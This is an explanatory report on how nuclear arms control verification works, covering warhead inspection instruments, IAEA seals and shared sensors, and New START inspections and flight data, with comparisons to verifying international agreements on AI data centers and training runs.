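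Taking home more than one copy makes cheating harder. Suppose the instrument keeps its program on a memory chip, and the host supplies 20 chips, five of them rigged. The verifier installs one and takes three home. The installed chip is rigged with probability 5/20. If it is, the three taken home are all sound with probability 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17, or 47%. The host therefore has about a 12% chance of getting a rigged chip installed while the verifier takes home only sound ones, and no other number of rigged chips gives it better odds. If the verifier took only one chip home, the host could raise its odds to 26% by rigging ten.

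With five rigged chips and three taken home, the verifier finds at least one rigged chip 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, it finds nothing wrong and installs a sound chip. If the host can tell which chip the verifier has installed, it can present a genuine warhead that day and try to cheat again at the next inspection.

These odds hold only if the verifier's engineers recognize every rigged chip they examine. If they recognize each one only half the time, the host's best odds rise to 22%. If they can't recognize them at all, the host can rig all 20 and always succeed.

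Before the inspection, the two sides test the instrument on radioactive sources that the verifier has checked with its own equipment. This reveals a broken detector or faulty analysis, but not a hidden switch, which the host can leave off during the test. MacArthur and colleagues add that a realistic source would contain several kilograms of plutonium or uranium and would have to stay in the host's facility. They find it hard to see how the verifier could keep the host from knowing which source was in the instrument. Electronic pulses could replace the sources but would not test the detectors.

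Between visits, the instrument, its spare parts and the test sources remain in the host's facility under seal, ideally in view of a camera. The host would then have to defeat the seal and the camera at the same time to tamper with them. But a seal does not protect against anything the host did before the two sides applied it. If an inspector finds a broken seal, the verifier has to repeat some of the earlier checks.

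### Three trials

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked together on inspections of this kind under the Trilateral Initiative. A Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov designed the AVNG for the initiative, with support from the American laboratories Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore.

The team had not finished the instrument when the initiative ended, but the American and Russian governments agreed to complete it. In June 2009 the Russian scientists demonstrated it in open and secure modes to an audience from both countries. They used several kilograms of plutonium as a known reference material and no warheads, and MacArthur and colleagues regard the project as only a partial test of joint development.

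At the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration, held at Los Alamos in August 2000, American experts showed a Russian delegation an instrument that checked six attributes: the presence of plutonium, its isotopic ratio, its mass, its age, its symmetry and the absence of oxide. Four computers collected data from the detectors, and a fifth combined the results into yes-or-no answers. The instrument confirmed all six attributes. MacArthur and colleagues call the design "host-driven", meaning that the host designs, builds and certifies the system before the other side gets a chance, often a very limited one, to authenticate it. Seeing the instrument produce an answer therefore gave the Russian visitors little reason to trust it.

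The United States had hoped to use such equipment at Mayak, a Russian facility for storing up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons. Russia was to build the instruments, but it eventually decided to store only plutonium that it had converted into unclassified forms. A barrier was then no longer needed to protect secrets, but inspectors also had no way to confirm that the plutonium had come from warheads.

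The UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, was the first project on warhead inspections between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. The researchers built a mock bomb called Odin, with radioactive cobalt and sodium in place of plutonium, so that they could test their equipment without discussing real weapons. Their first prototype detected cobalt-60, and they designed a second to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. Researchers from both countries worked on the design and published the software and circuit diagrams. Anyone can look for flaws in the design, but an inspector would still have to confirm that the chips in a particular instrument match it.

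None of these projects produced an instrument that both sides would accept for inspecting real warheads. Kütt and Glaser write that after thirty years of research, no system has both satisfied a host that it can safely measure secret items and given the inspector high confidence in the result.

### Why programmable parts are the hardest

Inspectors can compare a circuit board with a photograph, but this does not show them what the processor will do. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) notes that processors are likely to be the most complex parts of an instrument and therefore the hardest to verify. A few lines of software could turn on the green light whenever two items arrive exactly 17 minutes apart, and an inspector using test sources would be unlikely to discover this by chance.

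Some designers made the problem worse by using ordinary commercial products. An American attribute system built between 2005 and 2008 ran on a version of Windows XP. Its designers tried to compensate by buying parts without revealing what they were for and choosing among them at random.

Even if the software is sound, someone may have altered the chip. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes an attack that changes only the dopants, the impurities that control how a transistor conducts electricity. The attacker adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so the alteration is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya quotes a review's statement that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The quotation appears to come from *Physical cryptographic verification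 of nuclear warheads*, a 2016 research paper, not a review, by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues.

More recent work on chips supports the same conclusion. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues of ways to check chips during design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A verifier can manage without absolute proof, but a host that could hide its changes from these checks could put them in every copy, and random selection would then not reveal them.

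*An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes dividing the instrument into modules. One side would supply a module that particularly matters to it, and the design would give the other side a way to trust that module.

Other researchers have tried to avoid electronics. Kemp and colleagues propose a physical equivalent of a hash, which would protect the secret information without electronics or software. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) demonstrated a way to confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. They passed neutrons through the objects and into non-electronic detectors. Inspectors using this method on warheads would still need a reference warhead they knew to be genuine.

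### Processors from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser kept the electronics but chose a processor designed before anyone could have planned to use it in a warhead inspection, so its makers had no reason to add a hidden switch for that purpose. Their prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, with a 6502 processor from the 1970s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions, so it has little capacity to run a hidden switch. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip in detail and reconstructed its entire circuit, giving inspectors a reference to compare it with.

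The old computer was powerful enough for the job. The researchers wrote a program of about 4,000 bytes, short enough for an inspector to check instruction by instruction. The instrument records 262,144 gamma rays per measurement, which takes a little over two minutes at the rate the researchers expect in a real inspection. They used radioactive cobalt as the reference item and added a weak cesium source to make a fake. In 150 measurements of each, the χ² scores for the genuine item and the fake were clearly separate.

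A test with small laboratory sources is much easier than an inspection of a real warhead, where the two sides would also have to agree on how much difference to allow between weapons of the same type. The processor's age is also hard to establish, because manufacturers still make the 6502 and a host could supply a newly made, altered chip and claim that it was old. Kütt and Glaser plan to look for ways to confirm a chip's age, or to compare its circuit with the known design using X-ray microscopy.

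The rest of the instrument needs checking too. The researchers had to build two new circuit cards, one to power the detector and one to turn its pulses into numbers. A hidden switch on the second card could feed false numbers to a processor that nobody has tampered with. The secret reference recording still needs safe storage, and the researchers are considering punched cards for this. An old computer also cannot show whether the reference warhead was real.

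Old processors are practical for warhead inspections because the task needs little computing power. An AI data center needs modern chips with billions of transistors, so a developer cannot reassure inspectors by using old ones. Cankaya advises researchers on AI verification to put much less effort into processors that two rival states could both trust. He would rather have each side use its own devices to check the other's results, and share only simple optical parts that both can inspect.

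## Nuclear safeguards: seals and shared instruments

IAEA inspectors work in reactors, fuel plants and storage sites that belong to the states they inspect. Their job, known as safeguards, is to confirm that states have not diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. The material is rarely as secret as a warhead, so inspectors can usually bring their own detectors and read the full results. Their main constraint is time. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), and could not remeasure every container on every visit.

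Seals let inspectors measure a container once and then leave it alone. A *tamper-indicating seal* is meant to show that someone has opened the container, not to prevent them from opening it, and a worker with pliers could cut most seals off. If the seal on a drum of uranium is intact, last year's measurement should still describe what is inside. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. The IAEA puts seals on nuclear material, on critical equipment in the plant and on its own monitoring equipment.

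Geelhood and colleagues pointed out in their guidelines for the Mayak plutonium store that better monitoring between visits means inspectors have less to measure later. One instrument would have checked every canister on arrival. Inspectors would then have measured only a sample of the canisters in storage, relying on seals, cameras and radiation sensors for the rest.

The IAEA verified 26,000 seals in 2023 and more than 24,000 in 2025, when it averaged about eight per field verification and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras. Even if accidents broke only one seal in a thousand, inspectors would have to explain about 24 broken seals a year, any of which could be a sign of theft or diversion.

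### The life of a metal seal

For more than 30 years the agency's standard seal was a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. *IAEA Safeguards* describes how it works. Each cap has a number and unique marks on its inner surfaces, and staff record the marks before issuing the seal to an inspector. The inspector runs the wire through the container's lid and body so nobody can lift the lid without cutting the wire or opening the cap.

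At a later inspection, the inspector removes the seal, puts on a new one and takes the old one to headquarters in Vienna. Staff there open the cap and compare the marks with the original record. A host could copy the number on the outside fairly easily, but a replacement cap would have the wrong marks inside.

If the old seal is a fake, the agency learns this only after the inspector has left the site and the seal has reached Vienna. By then the replacement seal may be on an empty drum. According to the IAEA's 2025 report to its General Conference, a new passive seal is gradually replacing the metal cap. Inspectors can check this seal on site with a special reader and, if something looks wrong, measure the container again during the same visit.

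### Fiber-optic and electronic seals

Inspectors can also check the COBRA seal on site. Its cable contains many optical fibers, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. When an inspector shines a light through the cable, the uncut fibers form a pattern that even the manufacturer could not have predicted. The inspector photographs the pattern at installation and compares that photograph with one taken at the next visit.

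An electronic seal also records when somebody opened it. It keeps sending light through a loop of fiber and logs the time whenever the loop opens or closes. A plant operator can then open a container for routine work without waiting for an inspector, who later compares the log with the operator's declared schedule. The IAEA has begun replacing its older electronic seal with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which eight facilities in four states already use. "Asymmetric" presumably refers to public-key cryptography, which nuclear test monitoring stations use for their digital signatures. The agency finalized the design of a wireless version in 2024.

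Electronic seals and other unattended instruments can send their data to the IAEA's offices. These data have helped the agency keep track of nuclear material in Ukraine, where the war has limited inspectors' access to some facilities. The data also help the agency spot failing equipment early. According to the IAEA, its electronic seals, digital cameras and unattended instruments worked in more than 99.9% of uses.

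A seal that inspectors have to examine in person is much less useful when the host keeps them out. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. A year later, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). By November 19, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*), so the agency could not confirm whether the seals there were intact.

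### How far to trust a seal

Independent tests of seals have been discouraging. Roger Johnston led a team, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne National Laboratory, that studied hundreds of commercial and government seals. The team found that a practiced person with ordinary tools could defeat nearly all of them, often within minutes, without leaving signs that a normal inspection would catch. Expensive electronic seals were not reliably better than cheap ones. Many weaknesses had inexpensive fixes, and inspectors did better when they knew what to look for.

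In some ways, a state trying to cheat the IAEA would have a harder task than Johnston's team. It would have to defeat a particular seal on the first try, perhaps in view of a camera. But it would have far more money and time.

Defenders of safeguards reply that inspectors don't have to rely on seals alone. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* describes cameras and radiation monitors that run alongside the seals while inspectors are away, as well as surprise visits. In 2019 the agency used a right to enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two, on 149 occasions, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*. The agency has also approved a system that combines two kinds of containment and surveillance at a storage site in Brazil, so that inspectors need not measure everything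 again if one fails.

The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes material accounting as the IAEA's basic measure, with seals and cameras as complements. Inspectors count the items in a store, measure some of them and compare the results with the operator's records. A host that secretly emptied a sealed drum would also have to avoid detection by the count and the measurements. Accounting can therefore help catch a failed seal, as long as inspectors sometimes measure sealed drums too. Relying more on seals to save work makes the accounts less useful for this purpose.

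The 1,400 cameras pose a similar problem because they produce far more pictures than inspectors can study. The IAEA has authorized image-recognition software to help review the pictures at seven Canadian facilities. At some storage sites, it has also installed laser curtains, which detect anyone entering an area and can replace seals on individual casks.

### Using the operator's own instruments

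Seals work best on things that stay still. In a plant where material moves all day, inspectors need continuous measurements, and the operator has often already installed the necessary instruments. A second set would cost money, take up space, and might be impossible to add in a highly radioactive area. The IAEA therefore shares some equipment with operators and national authorities, an arrangement it calls joint use. National and regional authorities also supply some of the cameras and write some of the software that analyzes the data.

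When the IAEA uses an instrument it does not own, it can split the signal close to the sensor and send one branch to the operator's control room and the other to a sealed IAEA cabinet. If the agency took its copy in the control room, the operator could alter the signal before it got there. The splitter must also prevent equipment on one branch from affecting the other branch. Geelhood and colleagues add that sharing a signal must not significantly degrade it.

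Electronics inside the cabinet then sign the data, and the signed data can travel over the operator's network. The cable between the sensor and the cabinet remains a weak point. The IAEA is testing a component that uses time-domain reflectometry, which sends a pulse along a cable and times the echoes. A cut or splice changes the echoes.

None of this helps if the sensor is inaccurate. Inspectors therefore calibrate it independently by having it measure something whose true value they know. They also compare its readings with their own measurements, preferably at times the operator can't predict. An operator who had rigged the sensor would have to make it read correctly during calibration and every comparison. This is the same hidden-switch problem as in warhead inspections, except that IAEA inspectors can see the detailed readings.

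### Rokkasho

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid to separate the plutonium. It is designed to process 800 tons of fuel a year, containing about 8 tons of plutonium. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount needed for one bomb, so diverting a thousandth of the yearly total would be enough.

To find out how much plutonium is in a tank, the operator first measures the depth of the liquid. Thin tubes run down into the tank, and gauges measure the air pressure needed to push bubbles out of the bottom of each. Tubes ending at two different heights give the density of the liquid, ρ. If the liquid exerts a pressure *p* at the bottom of the deeper tube, its depth above that point is

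*h* = *p* / (ρ*g*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A calibration chart converts the depth into a volume, and a laboratory measures how much plutonium each liter contains.

Suppose the pressure is 30,000 pascals and the density 1,300 kg per cubic meter. The depth is then 2.35 meters. If the chart gives 10,000 liters for that depth and the laboratory finds 2 grams of plutonium per liter, the batch contains 20 kg. At full capacity the plant would process 400 such batches a year.

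If each measurement were off by about 1% at random, the errors would largely cancel out, leaving the yearly total off by about 4 kg. But if the operator set the gauge to read 1% low every time, 80 kg would disappear from the accounts, enough for ten bombs. Finding a small constant bias therefore matters more to an inspector than reducing random error, and it requires an independent calibration. While the operator adds known amounts of liquid to the tank, inspectors can record the pressure at each step and draw up their own chart.

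The IAEA connects its own pressure gauges to the operator's tubes at the most important tanks and takes a copy of the operator's signal at others. It can also compare readings across tanks. If 10,000 liters leave one tank, about the same amount should arrive in the next, so an operator who falsified one gauge would have to falsify others to match.

Samples from the plant go to an on-site laboratory that the IAEA runs jointly with the Japanese authorities. The agency also has the laboratories it relies on measure the same materials, then compares their results, which can reveal a bias in any one of them. But an accurate analysis would still give the wrong answer if somebody diluted a sample before it reached the laboratory, so the agency also has to monitor the sampling equipment.

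Even if nobody tampers with the gauges, a constant bias of 0.1% would leave 8 kg a year in doubt. Inspectors therefore have to use cameras, radiation monitors and knowledge of the plant's pipework to cover what the accounts can't. They learn most about the pipework while a plant is under construction, before walls and radiation make it inaccessible. The IAEA is doing this now at a fuel factory in Rokkasho, which Japan expects to complete by March 2028. The agency plans to rely heavily there on unattended instruments that send it their data.

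### The Buddy Tag

A treaty that limited the total number of warheads would present a different problem, because inspectors can visit only a few sites at a time. A host could have more warheads than it declared without the inspectors ever seeing too many in one place. One solution is to issue one tag for each warhead the treaty allows and require every warhead to carry a tag. Any warhead without a tag would then be a violation. But a host may consider a foreign device on a warhead unsafe, and tags could also reveal how the host moves particular weapons between sites.

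In the early 1990s Sandia proposed the Buddy Tag, which the host keeps near a warhead without attaching it. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), from Sandia and Princeton University, revived the idea in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*. When inspectors announce a visit, traffic in and out of the site stops and the host switches on its tags. Each tag has a motion sensor that would reveal if the host had brought it from another site after the announcement. The inspectors check the tags and then count the warheads by eye, without touching them. The number of tags must match the number of warheads, though any tag can stand for any warhead.

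Suppose a host has 110 warheads spread evenly over ten sites but only 100 tags. It could give nine sites a full set of 11 tags, leaving one tag for the tenth. A single random inspection would have a 10% chance of picking the tenth site. If the host moved the shortage between visits, ten inspections would still have a 65% chance of finding it. These figures assume that inspectors can find every warhead at the site they visit and that the host cannot remove any before they arrive. DeLand and colleagues say monitoring the site's perimeter is essential, but they did not work out how to do it.

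Princeton built the prototype's electronics from a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. The tag had to raise an alarm if the host moved it more than a meter, but not if the host moved it less than 75 cm. This is hard because the sensor can't register changes in acceleration smaller than about two millionths of the Earth's gravity. A constant error of that size would produce a position error of a meter after about five minutes and 73 km after a day. The Princeton team therefore also tried to recognize movement from statistical patterns in the data.

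One reviewer warned that a host could nudge the tag, rotate it and nudge it again so that the movements seemed to cancel out. The sensor therefore had to track rotation as well as straight-line movement. Another suggestion was a GPS receiver, which would be accurate to a few meters and could easily distinguish sites many kilometers apart. However, the host could broadcast false GPS signals on its own site.

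The tag also depends on seals. Sandia designed a metal box for the electronics that inspectors could close with a COBRA seal. The reviewers said the tag's effectiveness depended completely on its tamper protection and unique identifier. The project did not cover how the two sides would authenticate and certify the tags.

Critics have repeatedly pointed out that a host could put dummies beside the tags and hide the real warheads elsewhere. DeLand and colleagues reply that the host would then need a secret system for storing and maintaining the hidden weapons, which other countries might discover. Inspectors could also measure a few of the supposed warheads, but that would reduce the privacy the tag was meant to provide.

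### A seal on a server rack

An intact seal on a rack of AI chips would be evidence that nobody had opened the rack since an inspector counted the chips. The host would have had difficulty moving the chips to a secret data center or replacing them with faster ones without breaking the seal. Seals could also protect a verifier's own equipment in the building, as they protect the IAEA's cameras.

But the seal would not show what the chips were doing. Uranium in a sealed drum remains uranium, while a sealed rack can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model as soon as someone sends it a command over the network. It also would not show anything about racks elsewhere.

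Buddy Tags could help verify a limit on the number of racks without requiring the developer to declare where each one is. DeLand and colleagues note that the tags work less well for items with ordinary civilian uses. AI chips have many such uses, so an untagged chip would not be a clear violation the way an untagged warhead would. The chip might belong to a university or a bank that the agreement did not cover.

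Repairs would make seals harder to use in a data center than in a uranium store. If 5% of the chips in a 25,000-chip data center needed replacing each year, technicians would open racks about 1,250 times, or three to four times a day. Inspectors could not attend every repair. An electronic seal would log each opening, but a developer could still swap in a different chip during a genuine repair.

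## New START: declarations, inspections and missile flight data

Long-range missiles and bombers have no ordinary civilian use, and the United States and Russia each have only several hundred of them, so the two governments could build a treaty around lists. Under New START, which took effect in February 2011, each side told the other which weapons it had and where they were, and inspectors made short-notice visits to check the lists. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The New START Treaty*. Toward the warhead limit, each missile counted as the number of warheads it actually carried, and each bomber counted as one.

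### The list

Twice a year, each government sent the other an updated database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, base by base. The last one Russia sent, for September 1, 2022, gave a total of 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Between these exchanges, they notified each other of changes, such as a missile moving to another base. They sent more than 1,700 notifications in the treaty's first 11 months, or about five a day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011).

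Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the host applied the number with its own technology and could not change it later. If a missile was in a launch canister, the canister carried the same number. Inspectors could read the numbers from a spot that the host's escorts chose and compare them with the database. A missile whose number was not on the base's list would have been evidence of a violation.

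Because Russia supplied the numbers on its missiles, some American critics said the United States could not confirm that each one was unique. Inspectors would have noticed two missiles with the same number if both had been at the same base, or if one had been at a base where the database did not place that number. But Russia could have kept the second missile in a hidden depot and brought it out whenever the first was away. The IAEA's seals are designed to be much harder to copy than such numbers.

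A missile that never entered the database was a bigger worry. Under the START treaty of 1991, American inspectors were permanently stationed outside the factory at Votkinsk to count the mobile missiles that came out. They left in December 2009, and New START did not provide for their return. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch. American officials considered this enough because they had been counting Russia's missiles for 15 years and Russia was adding only six or seven a year.

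### An inspection from start to finish

Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, ten times at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. Russia had 35 facilities open to inspection, compared with about 70 under START, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019). START's quotas totaled 28 inspections a year, so New START allowed fewer inspections, but the share of facilities that inspectors could visit each year rose from about 40% to about 50%.

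When American inspectors wanted to check a Russian missile base, they flew to an agreed airport, so Russia knew they were coming but not where they would go. Once they had named the base, Russia had an hour to freeze activity there. No missile could leave, no closed silo door could open, and nobody could start adding or removing warheads. When the inspectors arrived, their escorts told them which missiles were at the base and how many warheads each one carried. The inspectors picked a missile only after they had this information.

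If the inspectors had picked a missile first, Russia, as host, could have given the true number for that missile and false numbers for all the others, and the count would always have matched. Because the host had to declare its numbers first, inspectors could expose a false one by choosing that missile. The briefing worked like the cryptographic commitment described earlier, and the freeze kept the host from changing the warheads once it knew which base the inspectors had chosen.

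These inspections were much more likely to catch a violation spread across many missiles than one concentrated on a few. A host with 400 deployed missiles might secretly exceed the warhead limit by 155, or 10%. If it put one extra warhead on each of 155 missiles, one random inspection would have a 39% chance of finding a violation, and ten would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If it put five extra warheads on each of 31 missiles, ten inspections would have only a 55% chance.

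To count the warheads, inspectors looked at the missile's front section after the host had removed the nose cone. The host could prepare the front section out of their sight and cover each reentry vehicle, the cone that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. Inspectors first checked that the room contained no other warheads, then watched or sealed the exits. They could measure hard covers before the host used them. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to check, from no more than five meters away, that the number of reentry vehicles matched the declaration.

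Nobody measured what was inside the cones, so the two sides did not need an information barrier. The treaty capped the number of warheads, which gave a host a reason to hide warheads but little reason to fake them. Inspectors could therefore count every cone as a warhead. The host had to prove any claim that another object on the front section was not nuclear.

### Who supplied the instruments

Both sides brought equipment, and the annex specified it down to the number of flashlights.

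| Equipment | Supplied by | Checked by | Operated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring tapes, compasses, seals | Inspectors | Host | Inspectors |
| Camera and printer | Host | Inspectors, who approved each print | Host's escort |
| Satellite-navigation receivers | Host | Inspectors, at two known locations | Host's escort, with an inspector |
| Neutron detectors | Either side, by agreement | The other side | Host's escort |

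The host could confiscate anything it thought might have a use unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors could not use their own electronic devices at the site.

The camera was the least risky piece of host equipment, because the inspectors were standing in front of whatever was photographed and would have noticed a doctored print. If they had a question about an object or building, they agreed on the angle with the escort, who took the photograph and printed it on the spot. Both sides then signed the copies for the inspection report.

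A rigged navigation receiver would have been harder to notice. Inspectors used the receiver to confirm that their escorts had taken them to the right silo. The host supplied it and could choose to use its own satellites, so Russia could control both the device and the signal. Before setting out, inspectors could test the receiver at two reference points, one of which they chose, and then seal it in a case. The reading had to be within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 meters from north to south. But a receiver with a hidden switch could have passed the test and then given a false position at the silo.

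Neutron detectors let the host show that an object was not a warhead. If the two sides could not agree to use the host's detectors, they used the inspectors'. Whichever side had not supplied the detectors could buy or examine one of each model in advance. It could also partly dismantle the detectors in storage, as long as it did not damage them. The advance sample gave limited protection, because the supplier could have provided an unaltered detector and rigged the rest.

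At the site, the escort took two readings of the background radiation at least 50 meters from the missile. If their average was *B*, the object could register no more than

*B* + 4√*B*

rounded up to the next whole number. With background readings of 95 and 105 counts, *B* is 100 and the limit is 140. If the object gave readings of 108 and 113, it passed. An object that emitted no neutrons at all would fail by chance only about once in 30,000 tests.

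The inspectors chose which point on the object to measure, but the escort chose where to take the measurement. A high background would have helped a cheating host, because an object could add 40 counts and still pass where the background was 100 counts, but 85 where it was 450. The treaty therefore required another location if the average background was above 450, unless both sides agreed otherwise.

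If the equipment failed or a seal on a receiver's case was broken, the team usually recorded the problem and continued the inspection. The two governments could then discuss it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handled disputes under the treaty.

### Flight data

During a test flight, instruments on a missile measure things like acceleration and fuel pressure and radio the readings, called telemetry, to the ground. Telemetry is the arms control evidence most similar to an AI company's logs, because the host's own instruments produce it.

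START relied heavily on flight data because the treaty limited the total weight that missiles could carry and counted each type of missile as carrying a set number of warheads. Analysts could calculate the weight from the flight data. Suppose the last stage's engine produces 50,000 newtons of force and the missile's accelerometer reads 20 meters per second squared just before the fuel runs out. Force divided by acceleration gives a mass of 2,500 kg. If the empty stage has a mass of 1,000 kg, the payload is 1,500 kg. The missile's maneuvers also showed how many warheads it was built to release.

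The American-Soviet SALT II treaty of 1979 banned each side from hiding flight data if that would impede verification, but did not say which data the other side needed. The country conducting the test therefore decided what it could encrypt. START removed that discretion by requiring each side to broadcast all its measurements. With few exceptions, it banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams, and capsules that carried the data back to the ground instead of broadcasting them.

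Each side also had to give the other its own recordings. The tapes were due within 50 days of the flight, according to a legal analysis of START on the Federation of American Scientists website. The host could merge recordings from several ground stations, provided it left nothing out. It also had to identify any periods with no recording or a poor one, and explain them where possible, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telemetry Protocol* (2002).

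The recordings were useless without a key for reading them, and START required that key to be provided within 65 days. New START kept this requirement for the flights it covered. Its annex on flight data, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, requires details such as the number of bits in each word, the number of words in each frame and the location of every measurement. If a missile sent 50 frames a second, each with 100 words of 10 bits, an analyst would have 50,000 bits for each second of flight and, without the key, would not know that word 37 was the fuel pressure. The host also had to demonstrate its playback equipment, offer to sell it to the other side and train the buyer's staff.

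The other country could check whether the host had edited a tape by comparing it with what its own receivers had picked up from the same broadcast. But those receivers might have missed part of the flight, and neither recording could show that the instruments on the missile were accurate. Radar tracking could expose a false acceleration reading but not a false fuel pressure reading. Outsiders have an even harder time checking an AI developer's logs because they normally have no independent recording to compare them with.

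New START required much less flight data. Russia was testing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones, so Russian negotiators said full disclosure would be unfair. After two senior American officials went to Moscow in January 2010, the governments agreed to share data from an equal number of launches, up to five a year each. Each country could encrypt data from tests it did not intend to share. The shared data excluded everything from the reentry vehicles. Under the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Agreement 2*, if a missile went out of control early in its flight, the shared data stopped one second later or when the signal was lost, whichever came first.

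In practice, the two sides shared much less than the maximum. Each agreed to share data from one launch for 2011 and one for 2012, as The Daily Signal and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange* reported. The Daily Signal complained that negotiators had turned a means of verification into a mere gesture of transparency. Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, had said that the United States did not need the data to verify the treaty. New START did not limit the weight that missiles could carry, and inspectors now counted the warheads themselves. But its rules on sharing flight data would be a poor model for AI logs, because a developer that could choose which training runs to disclose could leave out those that broke an agreement.

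### Satellites

Each country got most of its evidence from national technical means, the treaty term for satellites, radars and electronic listening equipment that it operated from outside the other's territory. The host never handled this equipment, so the verifier did not have to worry that the host had rigged it.

The host could still hide things from a satellite or try to blind it. In both START and New START, the parties promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means and not to conceal weapons in ways that would impede verification. They allowed ordinary cover at missile bases and shelters that protected weapons from the weather. START also required each side to display some weapons in the open for a time so that the other's satellites could photograph them.

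Satellite images can be used to count silos and find large construction sites, but they don't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Inspectors could count those warheads, though only on one missile at a time. The Congressional Research Service describes START's inspections as a way to confirm information from satellites and declarations, although inspectors also learned a good deal about how the other side operated.

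### The end of the treaty

The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the most it allowed. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to American inspectors, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending its database and most notifications but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

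American officials could still reach some conclusions without inspections. In its report for 2023, the State Department said Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have gone slightly over it at times. It could not determine that Russia had complied throughout the year, but it had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. This is roughly what one would expect from satellites, which would probably detect the activity involved in a large buildup but might miss a few extra warheads on existing missiles.

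Each government still has its satellites and the records it collected under the treaty, but their New START promise not to interfere with satellites has lapsed. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service noted that data collected under START, which expired in 2009, would stay useful as long as the same weapons remained in service. The old records are less useful for counting warheads, because a country can add warheads to a missile without replacing it. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

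### How much assurance is enough

In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which also covered lesser violations. It believed that the Soviet Union might break rules even when it gained no military advantage, and that letting it do so would be politically damaging. In practice, the two standards were similar. When Paul Nitze, a senior adviser to Reagan, defended a missile treaty in 1988, he promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not secretly deploy a militarily meaningful force.

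The George W. Bush administration's 2002 Moscow Treaty limited deployed warheads but had no verification provisions of its own. Each side declared its own total, and neither could confirm the other's. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, said this was acceptable because both countries planned to make the cuts anyway, but that reasoning works only while neither side wants to cheat.

The Heritage Foundation's *New START* compared the treaty with START and argued that only two of START's verification provisions had survived relatively intact. The Union of Concerned Scientists applied a different standard and thought the treaty's provisions would still let the United States detect any militarily significant breach involving mobile missiles.

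In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) apply the nuclear experience to AI. They argue that good verification means giving up worst-case thinking and planning, which is hard for governments when the stakes are high and they are unsure what a rival can do. They also argue that politics has limited robust nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect ambitious technical proposals for AI to face the same political obstacle.

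New START supports their point about politics. The treaty collapsed because Russia stopped cooperating during a war, not because the cameras or neutron detectors had failed, and better instruments would not have changed Russia's decision. The test-ban talks of 1963 had also stalled over a political question, how many inspections were enough.

Technology has been a bigger obstacle in some cases than in others. New START's inspectors could do their job by counting covered cones, but inspectors who had to confirm what was inside a container would still lack an instrument that both sides accept.

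A more serious objection is that small violations may matter more in AI than in nuclear arms control. A country that faces 1,550 warheads is not in much more danger if its rival secretly has 15 more. But if an agreement banned training models above a certain level of capability, a single secret run could produce the kind of model the agreement was meant to prevent. The verifier would have good reason to plan for the worst case and need a high chance of catching even one violation. Even the more relaxed standard of the 1970s would require that if one run could give a developer an advantage before anyone else had time to respond.

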